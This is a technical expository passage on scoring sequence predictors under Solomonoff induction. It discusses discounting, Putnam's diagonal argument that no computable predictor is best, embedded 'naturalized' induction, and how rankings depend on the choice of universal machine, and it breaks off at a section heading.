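A *discount* multiplies the score on turn $t$ by a positive factor $\gamma_t$, usually $\gamma_t=\gamma^{t-1}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a bit lost on the first turn counts in full, one lost on the second counts 0.9 and one lost on the third 0.81. The coin guesser then loses at most $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ bits in any environment, so the best discounted total is finite. Some totals remain infinite, because a predictor can lose any number of bits on a single turn. For example, a predictor that gives the right bit probability $2^{-2^t}$ on turn $t$ loses $2^t$ bits on that turn, and these losses still grow without bound after they are multiplied by $0.9^{t-1}$.

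A discount doesn't change which predictor is best. To prove it, group the score by history, as in the proof for a finite horizon. With $|h|$ for the length of history $h$ and $a_h$ for the forecast after it, the discounted total is

$$\sum_h \gamma_{|h|+1}\Big(\xi(h1)\log_2 a_h+\xi(h0)\log_2(1-a_h)\Big).$$

Each forecast still appears in exactly one term. Multiplying that term by a positive discount factor changes the height of its peak but not its location, $\xi(h1)/(\xi(h0)+\xi(h1))$. The normalised mixture predictor therefore maximises every term at once, so it is the best predictor under any positive discount. The factors must be positive because a factor of zero makes the forecasts on that turn irrelevant. For example, a finite horizon has factors of 1 up to turn $n$ and 0 afterwards, which leaves the forecasts after turn $n$ undetermined.

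The other predictors can change places. In the worked pair with $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted losses are

$$\text{A: } 1+0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4\approx 4.10,\qquad \text{B: } 0.9^9+0.9^{19}+0.9^{29}+\dots=\frac{0.9^9}{1-0.9^{10}}\approx 0.59 .$$

B wins easily because A's losses come early and B's come late. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, A's loss tends to 5 while B's grows without limit, so A eventually overtakes B, at about $\gamma=0.981$. Legg and Hutter put the effective horizon of a geometric discount at $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns. At that value of $\gamma$, the horizon is between 52 and 53 turns, which is within the stretch where A and B are tied without a discount.

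Choosing $\gamma$ is much like choosing a horizon. Hutter objects that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. He prefers discounts such as $\gamma_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, which puts half of the weight remaining from turn $k$ onwards on the first $k$ of those turns, so the horizon gets longer as $k$ grows. But judged from turn 1, this discount favours B even more strongly, with a discounted loss of about 0.015 bits against A's 0.83. Judged from turn 6, it favours A, because all of A's losses come before then.

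Hutter proves that if the average reward has a limit, and the discounted value from turn $k$ onwards has a limit as $k$ grows, the two limits are equal. The theorem holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount that never increases and has a finite sum. So where both limits exist, the limit of the discounted value can't distinguish predictors with bounded losses that tie on the average.

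### A pair that changes places for ever

The overtaking rule cannot rank two predictors if neither stays ahead. For example, suppose the endless string of ones is again the environment, and the turns are divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 turns and so on. Predictor C forecasts 1/2 on every turn in the blocks of length 1, 4, 16, 64…, and predictor D does so in the blocks of length 2, 8, 32, 128…. Each forecasts 1 on all other turns.

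| End of block, turn | Bits lost by C | Bits lost by D | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | D |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | C |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | D |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | C |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | D |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | C |

Each block is longer than all the earlier blocks together, so the predictor that loses bits in a block is behind at the end of it. The lead keeps switching forever, and its size roughly doubles each time. The pattern comes from Hutter, who uses runs of doubling length as an example of rewards whose average has no limit. C's average loss likewise keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit per turn, so averaging doesn't rank the predictors either.

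The lead can also keep changing sign when scores are totalled over all environments. Let C and D both follow the mixture predictor, except that each forecasts 1/2 on its own blocks as long as every bit so far has been a 1. On late enough turns, each such forecast of 1/2 lowers the total score by about $v$ bits, where $v$ is the combined weight of the machines that write ones for ever. For long horizons, the lead is therefore close to $v$ times the lead in the single environment, so it also changes sign for ever.

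A milder kind of alternation can be resolved by averaging or discounting. Jonsson compares one stream of rewards, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2…, with another, $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0…. The first stream's lead in total reward switches between $2-c$ and $-c$, so overtaking can't rank the streams when $c$ is between 0 and 2. But the average of the lead over time tends to $1-c$, which is positive if $c$ is less than 1. Jonsson calls comparison by this average the *average overtaking* criterion. A second method discounts both streams by a factor $\gamma$ and compares them as $\gamma$ tends to 1. In decision problems with finitely many states and actions, the same plans are optimal under both methods.

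Neither method can rank C and D in the single environment. The running average of their lead also changes sign for ever. With a discount of 0.995, C loses about 1.4 bits more than D, and with one of 0.9975, D loses about 1.7 bits more than C. The switching never stops. If $g(\gamma)$ is C's discounted loss minus D's, multiplied by $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, then adding up the blocks gives

$$g(\gamma)+g(\gamma^2)=\gamma(1-\gamma).$$

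The right-hand side tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so $g(\gamma)$ gets closer to $-g(\gamma^2)$. If we start from $\gamma = 0.995$ and keep taking square roots, $g$ alternates between values near 0.005 and −0.005, so the preferred predictor changes at every step.

The verdicts on three pairs, all in the environment that writes endless ones, compare as follows.

| Method | A or B | Haldane's or Laplace's rule | C or D |
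|---|---|---|---|
| Total at turn 30 | B | Haldane's | D |
| Limit of the shortfall | A | Haldane's | no verdict |
| Overtaking | A | Haldane's | no verdict |
| Average per turn | A | tie | no verdict |
| Discount of 0.9 per turn | B | Haldane's | D |

Jonsson reports that no explicitly definable ranking of endless reward streams can compare all streams of zeros and ones while meeting two modest conditions: raising the reward in one period and lowering it in none must improve a stream, and swapping the rewards of two periods must make no difference. The result carries over to predictors because every stream of zeros and ones is also the loss record of some predictor on an endless sequence of ones. The predictor loses 0 bits when it assigns probability 1 to the next symbol being a one, and 1 bit when it assigns probability 1/2. Overtaking meets both conditions but leaves some pairs unranked.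 A geometric discount violates the second condition, and the average violates the first.

### Legg and Hutter's bounded rewards

The intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter, the convergent counterpart of Soares's sum, covers agents that act on their environment and receive a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

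where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of the agent in environment $\mu$, and $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. The weights sum to at most 1, so $\Upsilon$ is between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter arrive at this condition by considering the two purposes of a discount, which are to keep the sum finite and to set how much early rewards count compared with late ones. They want a single definition of intelligence without a free parameter such as $\gamma$, so they require the environments' own rewards to serve both purposes. One of their example environments gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the rewards shrink as they would under a discount. Since every agent has a finite score, any two agents can be compared in principle, although Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex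 agents it is usually hard to establish which one ranks higher.

Strictly, the limit is a condition on a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and assigns rewards. Legg and Hutter make this point in their earlier report, in reply to the objection that the environment need not satisfy the limit if it is the whole universe. They argue that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. They merge the goal system with the environment only for simplicity.

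The condition can't apply unchanged to Soares's problem, because the log score depends on the forecast as well as the bit, and any environment that writes even one bit can give some predictor an infinite loss. A closer counterpart would use a bounded score, such as squared error, and let each environment set a stake for each turn, with the stakes summing to at most 1. Every predictor's total error would then be between 0 and 1.

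Unlike a common discount, stakes of this kind can change which predictor is best. Suppose two environments of equal weight have produced the same bits so far, but the next bit is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With equal stakes, the best probability to assign to a 1 is 1/2. If the stake on that bit is 1/2 in the first environment and 1/4 in the second, log loss in the first counts twice as much, and the best probability rises to 2/3. The mixture predictor remains the best only if environments that have produced the same bits so far also have the same stake on the next one.

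## A computable predictor and the sequence built to defeat it

The mixture predictor has the best total score at every horizon, but no program can compute it. Among the predictors that a program can compute, none is best. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, in an essay reprinted in his collected papers as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979). He was criticizing Carnap's project of defining a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and set out to show that no such definition could match what a reasonably good judge of evidence achieves without one.

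### Putnam's construction

Take any computable predictor $A$ and build a machine that repeats two steps:

1. Run $A$ on the bits written so far to get its forecast.
2. Write a 1 if that forecast is below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise.

The machine needs only a copy of $A$'s program, so it is one of the environments in equation (2). It writes the same string, the *defeating sequence* of $A$, whichever predictor is playing. Since $A$ gives every bit of this string a probability of at most 1/2, it loses at least one bit per turn and never does better on this string than the coin guesser.

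Step 2 compares the forecast with exactly 1/2. A program can do this because Soares's predictors output rational numbers. If a program could calculate the forecasts only to within 0.001, the machine could use the approximate values, and $A$ would still lose at least 0.997 bits per turn.

The coin guesser's defeating sequence is 0000…, an example from Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Laplace's rule starts with a probability of 1/2 for a 1, drops to 1/3 after the first 0 and returns to 1/2 after the next 1, so its defeating sequence is 010101…. Laplace's rule loses about 1,004.7 bits on the first thousand turns of that sequence. Haldane's rule has the same defeating sequence because it starts at 3/4 and agrees with Laplace's rule after the first 0.

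A more sophisticated predictor may have a more complicated defeating sequence, but that sequence is not much more complicated than the predictor. Suppose an $L$-bit program computes $A$, and the universal machine satisfies the invariance theorem. A fixed $b$-bit instruction can then make the machine run that program and, at each step, write the bit to which $A$ assigns the lower probability. The defeating sequence therefore has a weight of at least $2^{-(L+b)}$.

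In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out the two conditions that Putnam placed on an adequate method. First, on every computable pattern, the method's forecasts must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, a program must be able to work out how many more confirming cases would bring the forecast above 1/2. Carnap replied that the first condition was too strong. He thought no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example of a pattern, a law that makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red. He wanted to consider only laws of "finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Laplace's rule would still fail under that restriction, since each bit of 010101… depends only on the one before. In any case, Equation (2) includes every computable environment, as Putnam's first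 condition does.

Putnam blamed Carnap's approach and believed that another method could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest one that still fits the data. It will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that the method's success then depends on the list of proposals. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some that fail to give predictions. If a program generates the list, it therefore leaves out some computable hypothesis that could be true, and if the list is complete, the method is not computable. A mixture predictor is in the same position, because it can learn any hypothesis included in the mixture.

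### Every computable predictor has a better one

Putnam's argument concerns a single sequence, but it also yields a result about the total score. Let $A$ be a computable predictor that never forecasts 0 or 1. (The coin guesser overtakes any predictor that forecasts either.) Let $A'$ be the mixture that gives half its initial weight to $A$ and half to a predictor that assigns probability 1 to $A$'s defeating sequence. $A'$ is computable because both halves are.

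On the defeating sequence, $A'$ loses at most one bit in total, while $A$ loses at least $n$ bits by turn $n$. On any other string, $A'$ loses at most one bit more than $A$. If the machine that writes the defeating sequence has weight $w$, the lead of $A'$ over $A$ is therefore

$$L_n(A',A)\;\ge\; w(n-1)-(1-w)\;=\;wn-1.$$

When the weight is $2^{-20}$, $A'$ is permanently ahead of $A$ after at most 1,048,576 turns, so it ranks above $A$ under the overtaking rule.

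The equal split makes the proof simple but delays the overtaking. Giving the defeating sequence a smaller share adds less loss in all the other environments, as shown in these figures for a weight of $2^{-20}$.

| Share given to the defeating sequence | Most that A′ can lose on it | Most extra loss elsewhere | A′ ahead from turn, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1,048,577 |
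| 1/1024 | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits | 1,489 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 20 bits | 0.0000014 bits | 22 |

The bound is best when the share equals the weight of the machine, which is also the share that Solomonoff induction gives it.

Since $A'$ is computable, it also has a defeating sequence, and the same step produces a better predictor $A''$, then $A'''$, and so on. Each eventually outperforms all its predecessors. Even a mixture of the whole infinite series, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, has a defeating sequence, because a program can calculate the mixture's forecasts to any precision.

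So no computable predictor is best. Sterkenburg quotes a related 1998 observation by Vladimir Vovk and Chris Watkins that no computable way of accumulating loss gives the smallest loss, even if we ignore differences of a constant number of bits.

The best total at horizon $n$ is at least that of $A'$, so the inequality also implies that the shortfall of $A$ is at least $wn-1$. The shortfall of every computable predictor therefore grows at least linearly in $n$ and has no finite limit, so the limit can't be used to rank any two of them. Overtaking can still rank many computable predictors.

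At a fixed horizon of $n$ turns, by contrast, some computable predictor comes as close as we like to the best total. There are only $2^n-1$ histories shorter than $n$ bits, so a program can store a forecast for each, using rational numbers as close as needed to the best forecasts. But its program must be long. Repeating the calculation in the table's last row for a machine with an $m$-bit description puts $A'$ ahead by turn $m+2$. A predictor with an $L$-bit program therefore falls short of the best total from turn $L+b+2$ at the latest. To be exactly best at a horizon of a million turns, a predictor would need a program of at least about a million bits, apart from the constant $b$.

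### Widening the class of predictors

Solomonoff induction loses at most $\langle M\rangle$ bits in any environment $M$, so no sequence defeats it. Putnam's argument therefore gives another proof that Solomonoff induction isn't computable. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg presents the modern form of the theory as an attempt to find a weaker kind of computability to which the argument doesn't apply.

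This attempt follows an approach used for functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. Then the function that takes input $i$, runs the $i$-th function on it and adds 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every input, yet it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that sometimes run forever, because when the $i$-th function runs forever on input $i$, so does the new one, and the two need not differ. A program can list this wider class, which contains a universal function that can simulate all the others.

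For probabilities, the wider class is the *semi-computable* semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate from below. It includes the Solomonoff–Levin mixture. To approximate the probability that the mixture gives to a string, a program runs more and more machines for longer and longer, and adds a machine's weight to a total when that machine has written the string. The total never decreases, but nobody can tell how far it still is below the true probability.

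A predictor, however, needs a ratio of two such probabilities, and that ratio can rise and fall during the search even though the estimate of each probability only grows. Suppose that, after some history, the machines found so far that write a 1 next have a total weight of 1/8, as do those that write a 0. The normalised forecast for a 1 is then 1/2. If the search next finds a machine of weight 1/4 that writes a 0, the forecast drops to 1/4. If it then finds a machine of the same weight that writes a 1, the forecast returns to 1/2.

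Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the forecasts from below. If one could, we could use it to search for a run of ones after which the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. Such a run exists because Solomonoff induction learns an endless string of ones. We could then write a 0 after that run, search for another run of ones, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the predictor would give each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. It would therefore lose infinitely many bits in a computable environment, which contradicts the bound of $\langle M\rangle$. This is close to Putnam's original proof, whose second condition required only that a program could find such runs.

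| Quantity | What a program can do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of Laplace's rule | calculate them exactly | computable |
| Probability that the mixture gives a string | approach it from below | semi-computable |
| The mixture predictor's forecasts, normalised or not | make guesses that eventually settle on the right value | limit-computable |

A later guess at a limit-computable quantity may be worse than an earlier one. In a real forecasting game, somebody has to stop the calculation on each turn and use the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so some sequence defeats it. Sterkenburg argues that if no program could make that decision, the forecasts were never attainable.

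Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looking for the best of them does not help either. Putnam's construction still works if the machine carrying it out can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Sterkenburg shows that the construction also works at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

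Sterkenburg's conclusion doesn't contradict the proof that the normalised mixture predictor is best, because Soares allows a predictor to be any function, whereas Sterkenburg requires it to belong to the class it has to match. But the conclusion does weaken the case for semimeasures. If uncomputable predictors are acceptable, Sterkenburg sees no clear reason to prefer the Solomonoff–Levin mixture to a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions. The plain mixture is also uncomputable, but its probabilities sum to one.

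### An uncomputable standard

Many supporters of the theory accept that the optimum is uncomputable and treat it as a standard for practical methods. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Hutter uses the same phrase for AIXI. He thinks the theory has solved the conceptual problems of artificial intelligence, leaving "only" the computational ones. He compares approximating AIXI to approximating minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. Chess programs can't search the whole game, but their designers can still aim for perfect play.

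The comparison is imperfect, because chess is finite and a long enough search would find perfect play. A common way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to limit the number of steps each program may run. As the limit grows, the forecasts approach the ideal ones, but at any particular limit the predictor is computable, so some sequence still defeats it.

Sterkenburg doubts that the standard offers much guidance. He points out that for any computable method, one can design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The theory's case for the ideal was its universal reliability, which no approximation has. He says the remaining advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

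Neth also argues that more data need not bring two approximations together, because they may rule out different sequences. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that he cites, if one approximation gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but they would then all exclude some computable sequence. Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of Solomonoff's prior, which was meant to assume only that the world is computable.

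Scoring predictors by equation (2) partly answers these objections. Once the universal machine is fixed, some approximations are better than others, and a proof can sometimes show which of two is better, as it did for $A'$ and $A$. But no program can calculate the lead for every pair of computable predictors at every horizon. Suppose three predictors agree everywhere except after one history, where they forecast 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The leads between them one turn later determine the total weight of the environments that write a 1 next and of those that write a 0. A program that could calculate every such lead could calculate the mixture predictor's forecasts, which is impossible. So the score defines a standard for approximations, but applying it to a particular pair may require a proof that nobody has.

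### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Putnam's machine runs a copy of the predictor it defeats. Any predictor that runs on a physical computer is also part of a world that carries out its calculations, and Soares shows that this alone causes problems for approximations of Solomonoff induction.

He imagines a *bounded inductor*, which follows the elimination procedure but considers only machines that have descriptions shorter than $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ steps between turns. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, it may have to simulate about a million machines for a thousand steps each, or a billion steps per turn. A world that contains the inductor must carry out those steps, so it exceeds the limit of a thousand. The inductor therefore gives probability zero to every world in which it exists. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the inductor's running time rises with it.

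The inductor may still predict well for a while, because some small, fast machine may happen to write the same bits as the large world. If none does, the inductor eventually eliminates every machine it considers and can no longer make forecasts. The sequence that defeats the inductor also comes from a machine it doesn't consider. A short program can write this sequence by running the inductor, but that program takes more than $t$ steps per turn.

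Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by being larger than any environment it considers. A predictor inside its environment can't do this, so it must reason about computations it can't finish. Soares calls this reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about consequences of what one knows that one hasn't had time to work out. He wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of it existed.

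Soares calls the problem of finding a score for such predictors *naturalized induction*. The score would have to settle three open questions. One is which environments to include. Most Turing machines don't contain a given predictor, so scoring it in all of them would be strange, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world. Current physics seems computable to any finite precision, but the world once looked Newtonian, and Soares doesn't want the definition of the set to depend on today's theories being right.

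Another question is how to score a predictor when it and its environment can change each other. Soares asks whether a predictor should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Under equation (1), a predictor that could switch off the lights and then forecast darkness would score almost perfectly. The proof that the mixture predictor is best would also fail, because it relies on forecasts having no effect on later bits.

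The last question is how to weight the possible worlds. Soares wants simpler worlds to count for more, but worlds that aren't Turing machines may have no obvious description length.

Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle, and that may answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. A predictor with this oracle can consider environments that contain predictors as powerful as itself, but the oracle isn't computable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. If the probabilities are treated as prices, no trader with an efficient strategy can make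 unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The procedure achieves this by running much longer than the traders, so it too is larger than what it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists modelling a world larger than oneself as an open problem.

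## The same predictors scored under two universal machines

Every weight in equation (2) depends on the universal machine, and Soares doesn't say which one to use. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the only environments are four Turing machines, two that write ones forever and two that write zeros forever. Universal machine $U$ describes the first pair as 0 and 10 and the second pair as 110 and 111. The endless string of ones then has weight 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the endless string of zeros has weight 1/4. Universal machine $V$ swaps the two pairs' descriptions, so the ones have weight 1/4 and the zeros have weight 3/4. The scores over ten turns are as follows.

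| Predictor | On ones | On zeros | Total under $U$ | Total under $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a 1 probability 0.9 | −1.52 | −33.22 | −9.4 | −25.3 |
| Always gives a 1 probability 0.1 | −33.22 | −1.52 | −25.3 | −9.4 |
| Coin guesser | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Laplace's rule | −3.46 | −3.46 | −3.46 | −3.46 |
| Mixture predictor for $U$ | −0.42 | −2 | −0.81 | −1.60 |
| Mixture predictor for $V$ | −2 | −0.42 | −1.60 | −0.81 |

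The predictor that always outputs 0.9 beats its mirror image by almost 16 bits under $U$ and loses to it by the same margin under $V$. It also beats the coin guesser under $U$ and loses badly to it under $V$. The disagreement grows with the horizon, because each turn adds 1.58 bits to the gap between the two mirror images.

The mixture predictors lose much less. The one built for $U$ starts with a probability of 3/4 and gives the right bit probability 1 from the second turn on. Under $V$, its total is 0.79 bits short of the best after one turn, and the gap is the same after a million turns.

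### What the mixture predictor can lose

Suppose that the description lengths on $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $c$ bits for every Turing machine, and that both sets of weights sum to 1. Each environment's weight under $U$ is then at least $2^{-c}$ times its weight under $V$. Adding up the environments that write a string $x$ gives $\xi_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}\,\xi_V(x)$, so

$$\log_2\frac{\xi_V(x)}{\xi_U(x)}\le c\quad\text{for every string } x .$$

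If no environment stops, the shortfall of $U$'s mixture predictor under $V$ is a weighted average of these logarithms, so it is at most $c$ bits at every horizon. In the example, $c$ is 2 and the shortfall is 0.79 bits.

The same bound holds for environments that stop. If the end of the string counted as a third outcome, the same inequality would limit the total divergence to $c$ bits. By the chain rule, that divergence is the sum of one term for whether the string ends and another for which bit comes next. Neither term can be negative, so the next-bit term, the only one Equation (1) includes, is also at most $c$ bits.

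For suitable universal machines, the invariance theorem gives such a $c$. The bound still holds when every total diverges to minus infinity, because the shortfall is the difference between two totals that are finite at each horizon.

### Which rankings survive a change of machine

No such bound holds for the ranking of two arbitrary predictors, $A$ and $B$. Let $G$ be the weighted sum of $A$'s advantages over $B$ in the environments where $A$ is ahead, and $L$ the weighted sum of its disadvantages in the others. $A$'s lead is $G-L$. Changing the machine can divide $G$ by up to $2^c$ and multiply $L$ by up to $2^c$, so this argument guarantees that $A$ stays ahead only if $G$ is more than $4^c$ times $L$. For the predictors that always predict 0.9 and 0.1, $G$ is three times $L$ under $U$ at every horizon and $4^c$ is 16, so the guarantee does not apply.

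At a fixed horizon of $n$ bits, the choice of universal machine can reverse the ranking of any two predictors that never forecast 0 or 1, unless they give every string the same probability. Suppose $A$ scores better than $B$ under a universal machine $U$. Each predictor's probabilities over strings of $n$ bits sum to 1, so $B$ must give at least one string a higher probability than $A$ does. A second universal machine can pass whatever follows an opening of $k$ ones to $U$, and treat every other opening of $k$ bits as the name of a machine that writes that string. The string then has weight of at least $1-2^{-k}$, so $B$ scores better when $k$ is large enough.

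Over endless runs, some rankings hold under every universal machine. For example, the proof that Laplace's rule overtakes the coin guesser requires only that a machine that writes ones forever has positive weight. If a new universal machine lengthens that machine's description from 10 bits to 20, Laplace's rule may not overtake the coin guesser until about turn 26 million, but it still does. By the same reasoning, the improved predictor $A'$ overtakes the computable predictor $A$ under every universal machine.

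This fits a convention that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes in algorithmic information theory. Researchers treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every choice, and they state probabilities only up to a constant factor. By that standard, "Laplace's rule overtakes the coin guesser" counts as a result, but "0.9 beats 0.1" does not, because it depends on the choice of $U$.

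### Predictors that only come close to the mixture

A trained predictor will at best approximate the mixture for some machine, and its score can depend far more on the choice of machine than the mixture's does. Suppose the predictor loses 1,000 bits in one environment where the mixture loses almost none. This adds about 0.001 bits to the predictor's total weighted loss if the environment has weight $2^{-20}$ under $U$, but about one bit if it has weight $2^{-10}$ under $V$.

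Li and Teng bound this effect for squared error. Let a predictor's divergence from $U$'s mixture be at most $\eta$ bits over the whole endless sequence. When $V$ supplies the weights, its average total squared error exceeds that of $V$'s own mixture by an amount of order $c+4^c\eta$. Substituting $4^c$ into their theorem gives the explicit limit

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{2c}+\sqrt{4^c\,\eta}\right)^2 .$$

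The weights change by a factor of up to $2^c$ because the description lengths differ. Rescaling each machine's weights to sum to 1 can change them by a further factor of up to $2^c$. If both sets already sum to 1, only the first factor applies.

| Largest difference in length, $c$ | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit with $\eta$ = 0.001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 bits | 6.9 | 12 |
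| 10 bits | 14 | 940 |
| 20 bits | 28 | 760 million |

These are upper limits, and a particular predictor may do much better. But even a difference of 20 bits, less than three typed characters, makes the guarantee nearly useless. Li and Teng warn that the constants may be large.

### Whether a fixed constant is small enough to ignore

The usual defence is that $c$ stays constant as the data grow. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), say that the initial weights eventually stop mattering as observations accumulate, as long as none of them is zero. They concede that the weights can matter a lot in short-term applications.

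Neth uses a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show how the choice of machine can matter in the short term. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine, it is longer. Suppose the two programs are 5 and 15 bits long on the natural machine, and 15 and 5 bits long on the gruesome one. If these are the only two environments, then after ten zeros the natural mixture gives another zero a probability of 1024/1025, and the gruesome mixture gives it 1/1025. If a zero comes, the gruesome mixture loses about ten bits on that turn, and the two mixtures make the same predictions afterwards. The defence is right about the long run here, but it gives no reason to expect a zero on turn eleven.

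The length of the short term also depends on the machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a universal machine whose programs begin with $m$ extra bits that scramble an agent's first $m$ actions. A similar construction works for prediction. Let $V$ read $m$ random bits, run $U$ on the rest of its input, and flip the $i$-th output bit whenever the $i$-th random bit is a 1. $V$ is still universal, since $m$ zeros leave $U$'s output unchanged. But all openings of a given length up to $m$ are now equally probable, so the normalised mixture forecasts 1/2 on each of the first $m$ turns, whatever it has seen, even if $m$ is a million.

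Sterkenburg traces the disagreement to the order in which the machines and the string are chosen. If two machines are fixed first, the difference in complexity per bit tends to zero as the string grows. But scientists start with a particular body of data, and for a fixed string the difference can be any size, depending on which machines are then chosen. He adds that even with both machines fixed, there are infinite sequences on which the two predictors' forecasts never converge. None of these sequences is computable, because both predictors learn every computable sequence.

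Several people have looked for a machine that deserves to be the standard:

- Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) imagines a random walk among universal computers. Each random input bit turns a computer into the one whose behaviour it imitates from then on. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, they would give natural weights to the computers themselves. Müller proves that it has no such frequencies.
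- *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper also reports that Solomonoff once found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered some subjectivity desirable and necessary.
- *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people can converge on because it stands out. Each person could still write programs in a favourite language and pay for an interpreter. If the machine has short interpreters for the programs that matter, the constants stay small.

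Young puts a prior over all universal machines and mixes their predictors. He proves that every such mixture is itself Solomonoff induction on some universal machine, so choosing the prior amounts to choosing a machine. Data can still inform this choice, because conditioning on a set of past sequences shifts weight towards the machines that predicted them well.

### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction are that it depends on the choice of universal machine and that no program can run it. Supporters reply that versions based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the method. Neth argues that nobody can give both replies at once, because computable approximations need not converge. Their predictions may therefore always depend on the choice of machine.

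Neth considers the objection that an approximation is only a calculating tool, while the reasoner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones. He replies that a physical reasoner can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean to have an uncomputable one. Finding the right universal machine would still leave several ways to approximate its mixture. He sees no new difficulty for Bayesians who already regard a prior as a personal starting point.

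Soares's score has its own form of the dilemma. The mixture predictor for one machine has a shortfall of at most $c$ bits under another, but it isn't computable. Every computable predictor has a shortfall that grows without limit under either machine, and two such predictors may not rank in the same order under both. Part of Neth's argument doesn't apply to the score, because a scorer doesn't have to forecast. A proof that Laplace's rule overtakes the coin guesser holds for all universal machines, and using the proof doesn't require running any machine's mixture.

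### Simplicity or dominance

Since the choice of universal machine determines what counts as simple, how much of the theory's success is due to simplicity? Sterkenburg argues that the Solomonoff–Levin predictors are reliable on every computable sequence because they dominate every hypothesis in their class, and he finds it unclear what Ockham's razor adds. The proof of the regret bound supports him, because a mixture's loss is at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits more than that of member $i$, whatever the reason for the weight $w_i$. Even if long programs had the largest weights, the regret would still be finite against every member.

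Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem. The usual definition feeds a universal machine with fair coin tosses, which makes shorter programs more probable. He proves that other computable sources of input yield exactly the same class of predictors, as long as no single infinite input has positive probability. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program of a hundred ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The longer program is far more probable, but mixtures defined with this coin still belong to the same class.

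Sterkenburg also points out that every predictor favours simplicity by some measure, because probabilities correspond to code lengths. A predictor that always gives the next bit a 0.9 probability of being one assigns ten ones a code of 1.5 bits and ten zeros a code of 33 bits, so a run of ones is simple by its standard. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses is therefore empty until someone specifies which code to use.

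His argument is about reliability, but Soares's problem requires more than reliability. Two predictors can both dominate every hypothesis and still have different total scores, and which one scores better depends on the weights in equation (2). Simplicity therefore affects the score by definition. But the definition is no reason for someone who prefers other weights to switch, and those weights would also guarantee a finite loss in every environment.

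### Why a bad machine does more harm to an agent

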